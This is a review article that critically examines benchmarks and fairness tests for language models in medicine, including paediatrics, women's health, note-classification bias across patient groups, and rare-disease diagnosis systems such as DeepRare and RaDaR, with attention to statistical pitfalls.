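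In *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?*, Zhu, Bian and colleagues (2025) built a test covering 19 subspecialties from Chinese paediatric examinations and more than 200 real, anonymised cases. On single-answer exam questions, the best of 12 models, Qwen3-235B, scored over 90% at the junior hospital doctor level and 88.75% at the senior level.

The cases were harder. In the first stage, the model was given the history and examination and had to suggest, for example, a preliminary diagnosis or further tests. In the second, it was given the results and had to provide a final diagnosis or a treatment. The score was based 70% on the share of experts' key points that the answer covered and 30% on how closely its meaning matched the reference answer. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.58 out of 1.

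Those results probably understate what current models can do, because the team switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, and newer models have since replaced all 12. A more basic limit is that the test contains no adult cases. A score of 0.58 left room for improvement in paediatrics, but adult cases marked the same way might have produced the same score.

Benchmarks that include adults give mixed results on paediatrics. *MEDSYN* found a weakness in paediatrics, whereas in *When Cases Get Rare* GPT-5.2 did equally well in paediatrics and internal medicine. The evidence of weakness is most consistent for paediatric surgery. It was among the weakest fields in *LiveMedBench*, and Zhu and colleagues found that one small model, Mistral-Small-3.1, did markedly worse on it than on children's internal medicine, with 64.3% on the senior-level questions.

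### Women's health

*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure rate of about 60% across 13 models. This rate is less alarming given that the benchmark includes only questions a model had already answered incorrectly. Seventeen clinicians, pharmacists and researchers, working with the company Lumos AI, wrote 345 questions, and a randomly chosen model answered each one. The experts judged 249 answers (72.2%) correct and kept the other 96 questions for the benchmark.

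GPT-5 did best, answering 51 of the 96 questions correctly (53.1%). Had it also answered all 249 discarded questions correctly, it would have scored 87% on the full set. Its real score is probably lower, because it would have missed some of those too. The evaluator checked each new answer only for the error the experts had found in the original one, so an answer with a different mistake counted as correct.

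Of the benchmark's five fields, obstetrics and gynaecology had the lowest failure rate, at 56.7%, followed by primary care at 57.5%. Failure rates were higher for women's questions in oncology (67.8%) and neurology (76.9%), but these rates are based on only 11 and three questions, respectively. If the pattern held in a larger set, a developer who tested only on pregnancy and gynaecology would miss the fields with the highest failure rates.

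The models also had trouble recognising when a woman needed urgent care, which nine questions tested. The benchmark has no matching questions about men, so it can't show whether the models would have missed the urgency less often for a man.

### Psychiatry and the care of older people

Psychiatry accounted for only seven of the 247 studies that Matsuoka and colleagues reviewed. Gupta and colleagues, who also searched a psychology database and included studies up to June 2025, counted 180 psychiatry studies. Whether psychiatry looks neglected therefore depends heavily on where and when reviewers search.

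Patients and doctors do ask psychiatric questions online. Psychiatry supplied 7.4% of the cases in *LiveMedBench*, more than any field except gastroenterology and urology. Yan and colleagues do not single it out as a strong or weak field. Accuracy is especially important in psychiatry because psychiatrists rely heavily on what patients tell them, and often no scan or blood test can reveal a misreading of the notes.

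Unlike children, older people are well represented in the public notes, but researchers have built few tests around their care. One is *ADRD-Bench* (2026), a preliminary benchmark on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Most older patients do not have dementia, and their treatment is often difficult because they have several illnesses and take many drugs.

The errors that language models made on *LiveMedBench* suggest that they could struggle with older patients who have several illnesses. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of the 100 worst answers from each of several leading models. Between 35% and 48% failed to take account of details about the patient, such as other illnesses or reasons to avoid a drug. Another 22% to 32% applied a guideline too rigidly. A model has many chances to make both mistakes when the patient is an 80-year-old with kidney disease and six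 prescriptions. But the analysis did not separate patients by age, so it does not show whether older patients received worse answers.

### Whether scarce text explains weak scores

Yan and colleagues suggest that models do well in gastroenterology and emergency medicine because a lot of training text covers common conditions, and badly in dentistry and paediatric surgery because little covers those two specialties. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and some of their own results are evidence against it. Missing knowledge explained at most 8% of the worst answers from the leading models.

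On new cases from January 2026, they also let models look up medical sources before answering. If a model fails because it never learned the relevant facts, looking them up should help. GPT-5.2 barely improved, from 36.8% to 37.2%, while Qwen3-14B, a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, went from 8.7% to 15.5%. Gaps in training text may therefore matter much more for small models than for the strongest ones. However, the result covers all specialties together, so dentistry could still be an exception, and a model might still have lacked the facts it needed if its search was poor.

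The number of studies in a field is also a poor predictor of how well models perform in it. Dentistry has attracted a great deal of AI research, far more than the language model research on general practice, but it was among the fields with the weakest results in *LiveMedBench*. General practice has few studies and almost no public notes, yet primary care had the second-lowest failure rate in the women's health benchmark. A model can learn about coughs and high blood pressure from ordinary web pages. Immunology is one of the few fields where the measures agree, with few fairness papers and low scores.

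Researchers could test the training-text explanation directly by counting how often a specialty's terms appear in the text a model learned from. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) does this for clinical abbreviations. It starts with the number of documents, $N$, that contain both an abbreviation and its full form. Because an abbreviation can have several meanings, GPT-4o reads a sample of up to 500 of those documents and picks out the ones that use it in the clinical sense. If $r$ of the $n$ sampled documents do, the estimated total is

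$$\hat{N} = N \times \frac{r}{n}.$$

If 10,000 documents match a term and 300 of a sample of 500 use it clinically, the estimate would be 6,000 clinical documents. Researchers could repeat the count for dental and gastroenterological terms and compare the totals with a model's scores in the two fields to see whether the weaker field has less training text. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5.2's training text, so for now researchers can run this test only on models with open training data.

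## Measuring a gap between patient groups: a test on recorded consultations

Software that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note could work better for some patients than for others, but few researchers have checked. Only one of the 20 studies that van Buchem, Boosman and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *The digital scribe in clinical practice* compared groups of patients. The reviewers also asked six companies for performance data, and only one provided any.

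The exception was Ferracane and Konam's *Towards Fairness in Classifying Medical Conversations into SOAP Sections* (2020). Both worked at Abridge, a company whose software processes recorded consultations. They published enough detail for readers to check their conclusions, some of which are weaker than they first appear.

### What the program did

The program sorted each utterance in a conversation into one of five categories. Four were the sections of a standard note: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the doctor measures or observes), Assessment (the diagnosis), and Plan (what should happen next). The fifth, None, was for small talk and anything else that did not belong in the note.

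Ferracane and Konam trained the program on 52,000 human-transcribed conversations and looked for gaps between patient groups in another 5,000, which contained about 1.15 million utterances. Only 3.3% of utterances belonged in the Plan section, which Ferracane and Konam considered the most important for patients because someone who can look up the plan later is more likely to fill a prescription or book a follow-up visit.

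The researchers chose 18 groups that earlier research had linked to worse care, including Black patients, women, older adults and people in prison. They compared each with a more advantaged group, such as White patients or men, on all five categories, for a total of 90 comparisons. Seven showed a statistically significant difference in favour of the more advantaged group.

The program was weak by current standards, and a recent LLM would probably sort these utterances much better. But anyone testing a newer system would face the same measurement problems.

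### Which errors to compare

For any one section, the program can be right or wrong in two ways. In group $g$, let $TP_g$ be the number of utterances it correctly puts in the section and $FN_g$ the number it misses. Let $FP_g$ be the number it wrongly includes and $TN_g$ the number it correctly leaves out. Two rates follow:

$$\text{recall}_g = \frac{TP_g}{TP_g+FN_g} \qquad \text{false positive rate}_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g+TN_g}$$

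A program satisfies *equal opportunity* if its recall is the same in every group, and *equalised odds* if its false positive rate is also the same. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes these as the most common definitions of fairness in clinical prediction.

A program's output can be less reliable for one group of patients than for another even when its error rates are the same in both. Suppose a program that flags a disease has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in two groups. If 20% of the first group have the disease, a flagged patient in that group has a 67% chance of having it. If 5% of the second group have the disease, the chance is 30%.

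*Calibration by group* addresses this problem for programs that output a probability. It requires that

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{group}=g)=s$$

for every score and group, so that 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease, whichever group they belong to. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect program generally can't satisfy both this and equalised odds. Researchers seldom check calibration: Liu and colleagues found that only 14 of 435 studies comparing groups had done so.

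Another approach is to report *worst-group accuracy*, the share of correct answers in the group where the program does worst:

$$\min_g \frac{TP_g+TN_g}{TP_g+TN_g+FP_g+FN_g}$$

Accuracy is misleading when the target category is rare. A program that never put anything in the Plan section would be correct for 96.7% of the utterances in this study, so the worst group's recall would be more informative.

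Ferracane and Konam used three measures. The first was the ratio of the two groups' recall, and the second was the average of their differences in recall and in false positive rate. The third compared false omission rates, $FN_g/(FN_g+TN_g)$, which give the share of utterances left out of a section that should have been included. A ratio below 0.8, or an average difference below −0.1, counted as a disparity.

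In each of the seven cases, only one of the three measures crossed its threshold. Ferracane and Konam contrast this with datasets known to be unfair, where several measures usually cross their thresholds. The contrast offers only limited reassurance, because two of the measures can miss a real gap. If a group's recall is 10 points lower and its false positive rate 10 points higher, the average difference is zero, even though the program makes more errors of both kinds for that group.

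The recall ratio has a different weakness, which is that it can be close to 1 even when the program misses a much larger share of one group's utterances. If recall is 92% in one group and 89% in another, the ratio is 0.97, but the program misses 11% of the second group's utterances instead of 8%, over a third more. The results for Asian patients' Plan utterances fit this pattern, with a recall ratio of 0.97 but a false omission rate about 45% higher than for White patients. Part of that difference could also arise if Asian patients' conversations contained more Plan utterances, since the false omission rate rises with the number of such utterances.

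Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) review 63 fairness measures in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* and advise against combining the two error rates into one number. They find separate comparisons easier to interpret, provided researchers report them together.

### Ninety comparisons

The more comparisons researchers make, the more differences they will find by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 90 independent tests of a program with no real gaps would produce about $90 \times 0.05 = 4.5$ false alarms, roughly half in each direction.

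Ferracane and Konam used a stricter threshold of 1%, which reduces the number expected by chance to 0.9, or 2.7 if the three measures count as separate tests. Seven differences in one direction are more than chance would normally produce. But the tests were not independent. Two of the seven differences were in the None category, one for Black patients and one for Black women, so many of the same conversations counted twice.

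A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/90 \approx 0.0006$. Ferracane and Konam tested significance by shuffling the data between the two groups 1,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data produced a difference as large as the real one. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value they could get was about 0.001, so the study could not have met the corrected threshold.

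They also discussed only the seven cases that favoured the advantaged group, which suggests a more consistent pattern than the full results show. In their tables, at least eight combinations cross a threshold in the other direction, although the tables do not show which were significant. For example, the false omission rate for Plan was lower for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, than for the privately insured. It was also lower for psychiatrists' patients than for other doctors' patients.

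### Case mix

Two groups can get different results because they have different kinds of appointments. Suppose a program finds 90% of Plan utterances in general visits and 60% in eye clinics, whoever the patient is. If one group has 10% of its Plan utterances in eye clinics and another has 40%, their overall recall will be 87% and 78%. The nine-point gap comes entirely from case mix, the blend of illnesses and visit types in each group. In general,

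$$\text{recall}_g = \sum_v w_{g,v}\, r_{g,v}$$

where $w_{g,v}$ is the share of group $g$'s true cases that come from visit type $v$, and $r_{g,v}$ is the recall for those cases.

Ferracane and Konam tested this explanation by removing visits to certain specialists and recalculating the ratio of false omission rates. A ratio below 1 means the program omitted more for the disadvantaged group.

| Group and section | Visits removed | Ratio before | Ratio after |
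|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patients, Plan | Heart and eye specialists | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Hispanic women, Plan | Allergists | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Patients in prison, Plan | Infectious disease specialists | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Uninsured patients, Objective | Infectious disease specialists | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Older adults, Objective | Eye specialists | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Van Buchem and colleagues summarise the study as showing that visit type was the main reason for the gaps. The evidence for that is good in only two of the seven cases, those of Asian and uninsured patients, because the removed visits were harder for the program whoever the patient was. Allergy visits were harder only for Hispanic patients, so visit type cannot fully explain that gap. Infectious disease visits were not generally harder in the comparison involving prisoners, and the gap for older adults persisted. Ferracane and Konam did not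 pursue the two cases in the None category because they saw no clear harm from misfiled small talk.

The method also favoured the case-mix explanation. The researchers removed the difficult visits from the Asian patients' data but not from the White patients', which would shrink the gap even if both groups had the same mix of visits. A fairer method is to calculate each group's recall for each visit type, then average these using the same weights $w_v$ for both groups. In the eye-clinic example, that would give both groups the same recall.

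Even when case mix fully explains a gap, patients still experience the errors, but the remedy is different. A developer would need more conversations from eye clinics rather than simply more with Asian patients.

### How many patients a test needs

Removing one type of visit changed the ratio for uninsured patients from 0.67 to 1.71. A change this large suggests that the result depended on very few errors. At the study's average of 230 utterances per conversation, the data included only about 55 conversations with uninsured patients and 35 with patients in prison.

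Small groups make even large gaps uncertain. Suppose a program finds 360 of 400 true cases in a large group and 16 of 20 in a small one, so that recall is 90% and 80%. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap, in percentage points, is

$$10 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400}+\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 10 \pm 18$$

The true gap could be anything from 28 points in favour of the large group to 8 points in favour of the small one. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small group's 20 cases, so adding patients from the large group would hardly reduce it.

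Researchers can calculate in advance how many cases they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 80% at the 5% threshold, the number of true cases in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1+0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9-0.8)^2} = 196$$

If a small group makes up 5% of patients and 2% of the group have the condition, one record in 1,000 is a true case from that group. A random sample would need about 196,000 records to include 196 such cases. Sampling only from the small group reduces this to 9,800 records, but clinicians may still have to read all of them to find the true cases. Detecting a five-point gap, between 90% and 85%, would take about 680 true cases per group.

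These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but utterances from one conversation share a doctor, a patient and a topic. Ferracane and Konam do not say whether they shuffled utterances or whole conversations in their significance tests. If they shuffled utterances, the tests would have made the results look more certain than they were.

In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) got enough cases from a small group by deliberately selecting them. Of the 754 notes they took from MIMIC-IV, 366 were about gender-expansive patients. But Matos and colleagues found that studies of fairness measures rarely report confidence intervals and largely neglect sample size.

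### A small gap can hide poor performance

A program can also have a small gap because it works badly for everyone. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) tested models that write chest X-ray reports. They trained their own model, also called FairLLaVA, to ignore signs of a patient's age, sex and race, and compared it with LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general one. The scores below are from GREEN, which uses a language model to count clinically significant errors in a report. Higher scores are better, and each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group scores.

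| Model | Overall score | Gap by race | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.10 | 1.88 | 3.92 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.82 | 8.02 | 16.91 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.32 | 9.97 | 12.29 |

No racial group would be better off with Qwen than with FairLLaVA, even though Qwen is the fairest model when judged only by its gaps. A model's average lies between the scores of its best and worst groups, so no group's score can differ from the average by more than the gap. Qwen's best group therefore scored at most $16.10+1.88=17.98$, and FairLLaVA's worst group scored at least $34.32-9.97=24.35$.

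FairLLaVA had a smaller gap between age groups than LLaVA-Rad. Its gap between racial groups was not smaller on the same measure, but it was on another measure of clinical accuracy. The gaps are uncertain because they depend on the two most extreme groups. One analysis of the test set included 1,381 studies from White patients but only 51 from Hispanic patients.

To account for overall quality, Bhosale and colleagues divide the overall score $M$ by one plus the gap $\Delta$:

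$$\text{equity-scaled score} = \frac{M}{1+\Delta}$$

This does not solve the problem. By race, Qwen gets 5.59 and FairLLaVA 3.11, so the much weaker model still ranks higher. The ranking also reverses if the same scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, with FairLLaVA at about 0.31 and Qwen at about 0.16.

Reporting each group's score with its confidence interval avoids these difficulties. Matos and colleagues argue that developers should aim for a minimum acceptable performance in every group instead of pursuing equality regardless of the consequences. A model that performs equally poorly for everyone would fail that standard.

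### Changing only the patient's identity

All the tests described so far compare different patients. An identity-swap test uses the same case twice and changes only the patient's stated identity, for example from a man to a woman. Such tests are much less common. Liu and colleagues found measures of this kind in only seven of the 467 studies they reviewed.

The two methods detect different problems. Comparing real groups can reveal worse performance from any cause, including thin records or unfamiliar ways of describing symptoms, but it may not show which one. An identity-swap test can show that a model reacts to the identity itself, but it misses problems caused by other differences in real patients' notes because the rest of the text stays the same. A model also passes if it gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

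A changed answer can have causes other than bias. Sex or age can be medically relevant, and language models often give different answers to the same question. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this random variation by giving a model each of 16 invented cases ten times, unchanged. The model made a series of decisions about each patient, such as whether to admit them or prescribe an opioid. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between identical runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

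An identity-swap test therefore needs this baseline, but a result that matches the baseline does not prove that a model is fair. Suppose a model recommends an action with probability $p_A$ for one identity and $p_B$ for the other. Two runs with the same identity disagree with probability $f=2p(1-p)$. The expected rate of disagreement after a swap is

$$\frac{f_A+f_B}{2}+(p_A-p_B)^2$$

If a model prescribes an opioid to 50% of men and 60% of women with the same symptoms, two runs on the same patient will differ 49% of the time on average, and swapping the patient's gender raises this baseline only to 50%. The direction of the changes shows the gap more clearly. In 100 pairs, about 30 would have an opioid prescribed only to the woman and 20 only to the man. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the changes favour one side, which is possible with one run per version if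 there are enough cases.

### Missing tests and missing labels

Few studies of clinical text have measured fairness on patient data. *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 such studies, found in an October 2023 search, all using data from US hospitals. Most compared patients by gender or race, and fewer compared them by age.

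More recent reviews cover narrower fields. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (2026) found that 5 of 201 papers raised fairness between groups, and only some of those reported results by group. Huang, Tse and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, reviewed 40 studies that used LLMs on children's clinical text. Of these, 24 did not specify the ages of subgroups such as adolescents, which makes it hard to compare results for younger and older children. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a plan for a broader review of studies published since 2017.

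Data often record a patient's group unreliably or not at all. The consultation dataset had a single field for race and ethnicity, so a patient could not be recorded as both Black and Hispanic, and some conversations lacked other details. Ferracane and Konam also had to use rough substitutes, counting anyone who weighed at least 250 pounds as obese, whatever their height, and using visits to a psychiatrist to identify patients with mental illness.

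Random errors in these labels tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose recall is 90% in one group and 70% in another, but a fifth of the patients recorded in the second group actually belong to the first. Measured recall in the second group would be $0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 74\%$, and the gap would appear to be 16 points instead of 20. Non-random errors could make the gap look smaller or larger. Anadria and colleagues found that most studies did not explain how the labels were assigned.

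Researchers sometimes estimate missing labels. In the US, they can infer a patient's likely race from a surname and address. Bhosale and colleagues predicted age group from chest X-rays, correctly for about 73% of those in MIMIC. Estimated labels would introduce the same kind of error into the comparison.

A preferred-language field does not show which language the patient spoke during a visit or whether an interpreter was present. Both matter when software works from a recording, but the consultation study did not compare patients by language.

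Sometimes the labels exist but researchers are not allowed to use them. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) aimed to compare its software's performance by characteristics such as ethnicity, disability and preferred language, but the organisations in charge of the data refused to let the researchers link the notes to patient identifiers because of the privacy risk.

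## Rare diseases: too few cases to learn from

Researchers can test a model on extra records from a small group only if enough patients exist. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 340 patients in the United States, and detecting a ten-point gap in recall would require testing on nearly 200 of them.

Training a model on so few patients is harder still. Researchers have tried searching hospital notes for patients whom the usual codes miss, letting a model look up diseases while it works, and creating synthetic patients.

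### A long tail of disorders

By the usual European definition, a rare disease affects fewer than one person in 2,000. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* counts more than 7,000 such diseases, which together affect over 300 million people. Patients wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis.

Most rare diseases have only a handful of published cases, while a few have many, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. RareArena, a collection of published case reports, has 49,760 cases covering more than 4,000 diseases, or about 12 per disease on average. Chen, Zhou and colleagues, who used the collection to train a model called RaDaR, found the cases very unevenly spread across diseases (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026).

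The test collections are lopsided too. RareBench, a widely used benchmark, has 1,122 public cases, and *CausalOdyssey* (2026) reports that 624 of them come from one database of rare metabolic diseases, mainly in children. These cases cover only 74 diseases, so a model that diagnosed those 74 well could get a good score while failing on thousands of others. A larger public collection has 10,374 patients with 780 diagnoses, but *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one contributor's account supplied 98.7% of its records.

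### Patients whom billing codes miss

Hospitals record diagnoses for billing with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Rare-disease specialists use a more detailed catalogue, Orphanet, which gives each disorder its own code. According to *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), more than half of Orphanet's codes have no direct match in the ICD. Hospitals have to file patients with these disorders under broader codes, so researchers who search by code will not find those patients.

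Eiz AlDin and colleagues searched the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. A language model picked out possible names of rare diseases, checked each in context and matched it to Orphanet. It went through the notes twice, once on a setting that gives consistent output and once on one that gives more varied output and so catches more. It flagged 223 patients. Four medical students then read the passages, and the team kept the 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed. These patients had 192 diagnoses of 120 different diseases.

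About one in seven patients in this sample therefore had a rare disease recorded in their notes. The team did not count how many of the 145 a search by billing code would have found, so the size of the undercount is unknown. A search of notes also misses anyone whose doctors never wrote down the right disease.

The team then tested five open models on the 145 patients. Software turned each discharge summary into a list of symptoms and findings in a standard vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology, with about 128 entries per patient. Each model received the list without the note and named the ten most likely rare diseases. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first for 20.3% of the diagnoses and included it in its ten guesses for 40.1%. OpenBioLLM 70B, a medically fine-tuned version of an earlier Llama, included the right disease in its ten guesses for 26.3%.

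All five models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The test is also unusually hard. Some older benchmarks give a tenth as many findings per patient, chosen because they matter. A list of 128 findings includes everything the summary mentions, including the patient's other illnesses, and the rare disease may be an old diagnosis unrelated to the hospital stay. The models did better when a patient's findings matched the published description of the disease closely.

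### Looking the disease up

If a model's training data contains too little about a disease, the model could search for the missing facts. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) describes DeepRare, a system in which a language model does this by controlling more than 40 tools and sources. *Nature* published the work in February 2026.

DeepRare first converts the description of a patient into standard terms. It then searches the medical literature, the web and a bank of earlier cases for similar patients, and runs older diagnostic programs on the same terms. The model drafts a list of candidate diseases from the results. It looks up each candidate and compares the disease's description with the patient, and if none fits, it searches again.

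Given lists of symptoms and findings, DeepRare's first guess was right in 57.2% of cases on average across the datasets, compared with 33.4% for the best language model working alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning. The tools account for most of the difference. On five public datasets, GPT-4o scored 26.1% alone and 54.7% as the model inside DeepRare. In *LiveMedBench*, GPT-5.2 gained far less from looking things up, perhaps because GPT-4o is an older model and perhaps because models know less about rare diseases.

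The average hides a wide spread:

| Source of the cases | Cases | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (RareBench's MME set) | 40 | 78% |
| Reports uploaded by scientists or patients (MyGene2) | 146 | 74% |
| Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | 975 | 58% |
| Boston hospital notes (MIMIC-IV-Rare) | 1,875 | 29% |

The 57.2% figure excludes Xinhua because privacy rules prevented the commercial models from being used on its records. The figure appears to be a simple average over datasets, in which case the 40 cases from research papers count as much as the 1,875 from Boston. Cases in papers tend to be typical and well described, so 29% is the better guide to how DeepRare would perform on lists drawn from ordinary hospital notes.

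For diseases with ten or fewer test cases, Zhao and colleagues report a different measure, the share of diseases on which accuracy was above 80%. DeepRare reached that level on 31.8% of them and DeepSeek-R1 alone on 26.6%. The measure is coarse, since one correct answer is enough for a disease with a single test case, but the results suggest that the tools help less with diseases that have few cases than the averages imply.

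DeepRare also did better than five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 cases from Xinhua, its first guess was right 64.4% of the time and theirs 54.6%. The physicians could search the web, but they worked from the same lists of terms as DeepRare and saw neither the notes nor the patients.

Rare-disease specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five diagnoses were all wrong. In 41%, the system had weighted the findings badly, for example by giving too much weight to a common antibody and too little to a very low enzyme level that pointed to the right disease. In another 38.5%, it had picked a close mimic that the listed symptoms could not rule out. Factual errors explained only 2.5%. A genetic test can distinguish a disease from its mimic when more text about the disease will not. Adding gene sequences for 168 Xinhua patients raised DeepRare's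 accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1%.

### Building synthetic cases

RaDaR relies on training instead of tools. It has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Chen and colleagues trained it on 49,170 real published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones generated by a model.

The synthetic cases start from Orphanet, which lists the findings that go with each disease and roughly how often each occurs. "Frequent", for instance, means in 30% to 79% of patients. To create a patient, a program:

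1. picks up to three of the disease's common findings as the main complaints;
2. adds each remaining finding with a probability that matches its frequency, so that an occasional symptom appears in only a few of the invented patients;
3. replaces up to three findings with broader terms, because real notes are often vague;
4. swaps in a few findings from diseases that look similar;
5. sometimes drops a fifth or a half of a long list, because real notes are incomplete.

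GPT-4o then wrote the list up as a case summary. Its first instructions left out the name of the disease, which stopped it from producing the textbook description. In a second round, it received the name and corrected anything implausible. The team generated 30 sets of findings per disease. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out the reasoning from each case to its diagnosis, and the team trained RaDaR on it. Finally, they trained RaDaR on pairs of its own answers, one right and one wrong.

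The method can only recombine what the database already contains, so if doctors have mostly described a disease in children, or in one population, the invented patients will resemble those patients.

### What the synthetic cases added

The synthetic cases made the most difference for diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding them increased the training data's coverage of these diseases from 3.5% to 32.8%. The share of cases in this group where the right disease was among five guesses rose by 7.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues measured this accuracy gain on a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, so RaDaR's own gain could differ.

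The 3.5% figure overstates the shortage. The team set aside up to three real cases of each disease for testing, which left none for training on diseases with three or fewer. A developer who trained on every published case would have a higher figure but no cases left to test the model on.

A model trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.1% overall, slightly above the 37.6% for a model trained only on real cases. The full synthetic set is more than twice as large, so the higher score does not show that a synthetic case is as useful for training as a real one.

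The team also varied the number of synthetic cases per disease, $n$, from 1 to 30. Overall accuracy on RareArena followed the curve

$$\text{accuracy} \approx c\,n^{0.082}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent describes accuracy on the whole test set. It does not describe how many diseases the training data covers, or accuracy on the rarest ones. Doubling $n$ multiplies accuracy by $2^{0.082} \approx 1.06$, a relative improvement of about 6%, so a model at 40% would reach a little over 42%. On records from outside hospitals the exponent was 0.056, or about 4% per doubling, and the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 7%.

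Chen and colleagues take this curve to show that adding synthetic cases predictably improves performance, but the improvement is slow. Raising accuracy by half would take about 140 times as many cases, far beyond the range they tested, and every additional case would draw on the same database entry.

### RaDaR in doctors' hands

In tests on the records of 334 patients at four hospitals, RaDaR's five guesses included the right disease for 66.9% of patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital and 72.6% at Xuanwu Hospital, both in Beijing, 84.1% at Xijing Hospital in Xi'an, and 48.1% at a women's and children's hospital in Singapore. On the Peking Union records, it beat DeepSeek-R1, a model about 20 times its size, by five points.

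The team also replayed the histories of 113 patients at two of the hospitals, visit by visit. In 61% of cases, RaDaR listed the final diagnosis before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. The average lead was 1.9 months. These patients had gone an average of 46 months from first symptoms to suspicion, and 40 of those months had passed before they reached the specialist hospital, so a tool used there can remove only a small part of the delay. The replay also did not measure the burden of following up the wrong suggestions on each list.

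A randomised trial tested whether doctors would use RaDaR's answers. Of 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, 76 completed it. Each diagnosed five real rare-disease cases unaided, then tried again with either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. The search-only group improved from 11.5% correct to 28.0%, and the RaDaR group from 13.3% to 49.4%. The final difference between the groups was 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). RaDaR did not slow the doctors down.

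This is good evidence that RaDaR helps more than a search engine, but not that it helps more than a general chatbot, because the rules barred the search group from using any language model. Since every case was a rare disease, the trial also could not measure how often RaDaR would lead a doctor to suspect a rare disease in a patient with a common condition.

Doctors who used RaDaR were also more confident in their wrong answers, reporting high confidence in 65.9% of them, compared with 27.1% in the search group. The RaDaR group gave fewer wrong answers overall but still had a higher rate of confident errors. The percentages work out at 60 confident errors in 180 answers with RaDaR (33%) and 39 in 200 without it (20%). A confident wrong diagnosis can lead doctors to stop looking for the right one, though the trial did not follow any patients to see whether that would happen.

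### Why the results conflict

The headline figures for MIMIC-RD, DeepRare and RaDaR measure different things. MIMIC-RD's is 40% with ten guesses allowed, DeepRare's is 57% with one, and RaDaR's is 67% with five, at its largest test hospital. The number of guesses is not the main difference, because MIMIC-RD allowed the most and has the lowest score.

The form of the input matters more. Chen and colleagues ran RaDaR on the same patients twice, once with the full text of the record and once with only a list of symptoms and findings that software had extracted from it. They also ran DeepRare, which depends heavily on such lists. These are the percentages of patients for whom each had the right disease among its guesses, with DeepRare's calculated from the gaps that the team reports:

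| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full record | RaDaR, list only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9 | 35.1 | 32.2 |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6 | 28.6 | 37.1 |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

With the full record, RaDaR did far better than DeepRare. With the list alone, it did about as well, slightly better at one hospital and slightly worse at two, where the differences were only two or three patients. The table is therefore weak evidence that specialised training works better than looking things up. DeepRare also ran without one of its diagnostic programs, which was offline, and without the earlier cases that its developers had not released.

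Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*. They trained a model called RareSeek-R1 partly on 48,852 hospital records. Its first guess was right for 68.4% of patients when given the full record and 19.2% when given the list, which left out test results, family history, the course of the illness and the response to treatment.

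Some of the information a full record adds may be hints from the doctors. A note that mentions a genetic finding or a drug that helped can nearly reveal the diagnosis without naming the disease. Chen and colleagues cut each record off before the diagnosis first appeared, which removes the name but leaves the earlier clues. Results can depend heavily on how far the work-up has gone. On RareArena, RaDaR scored 42.5% when the text stopped before the decisive tests and 70.3% when it included them.

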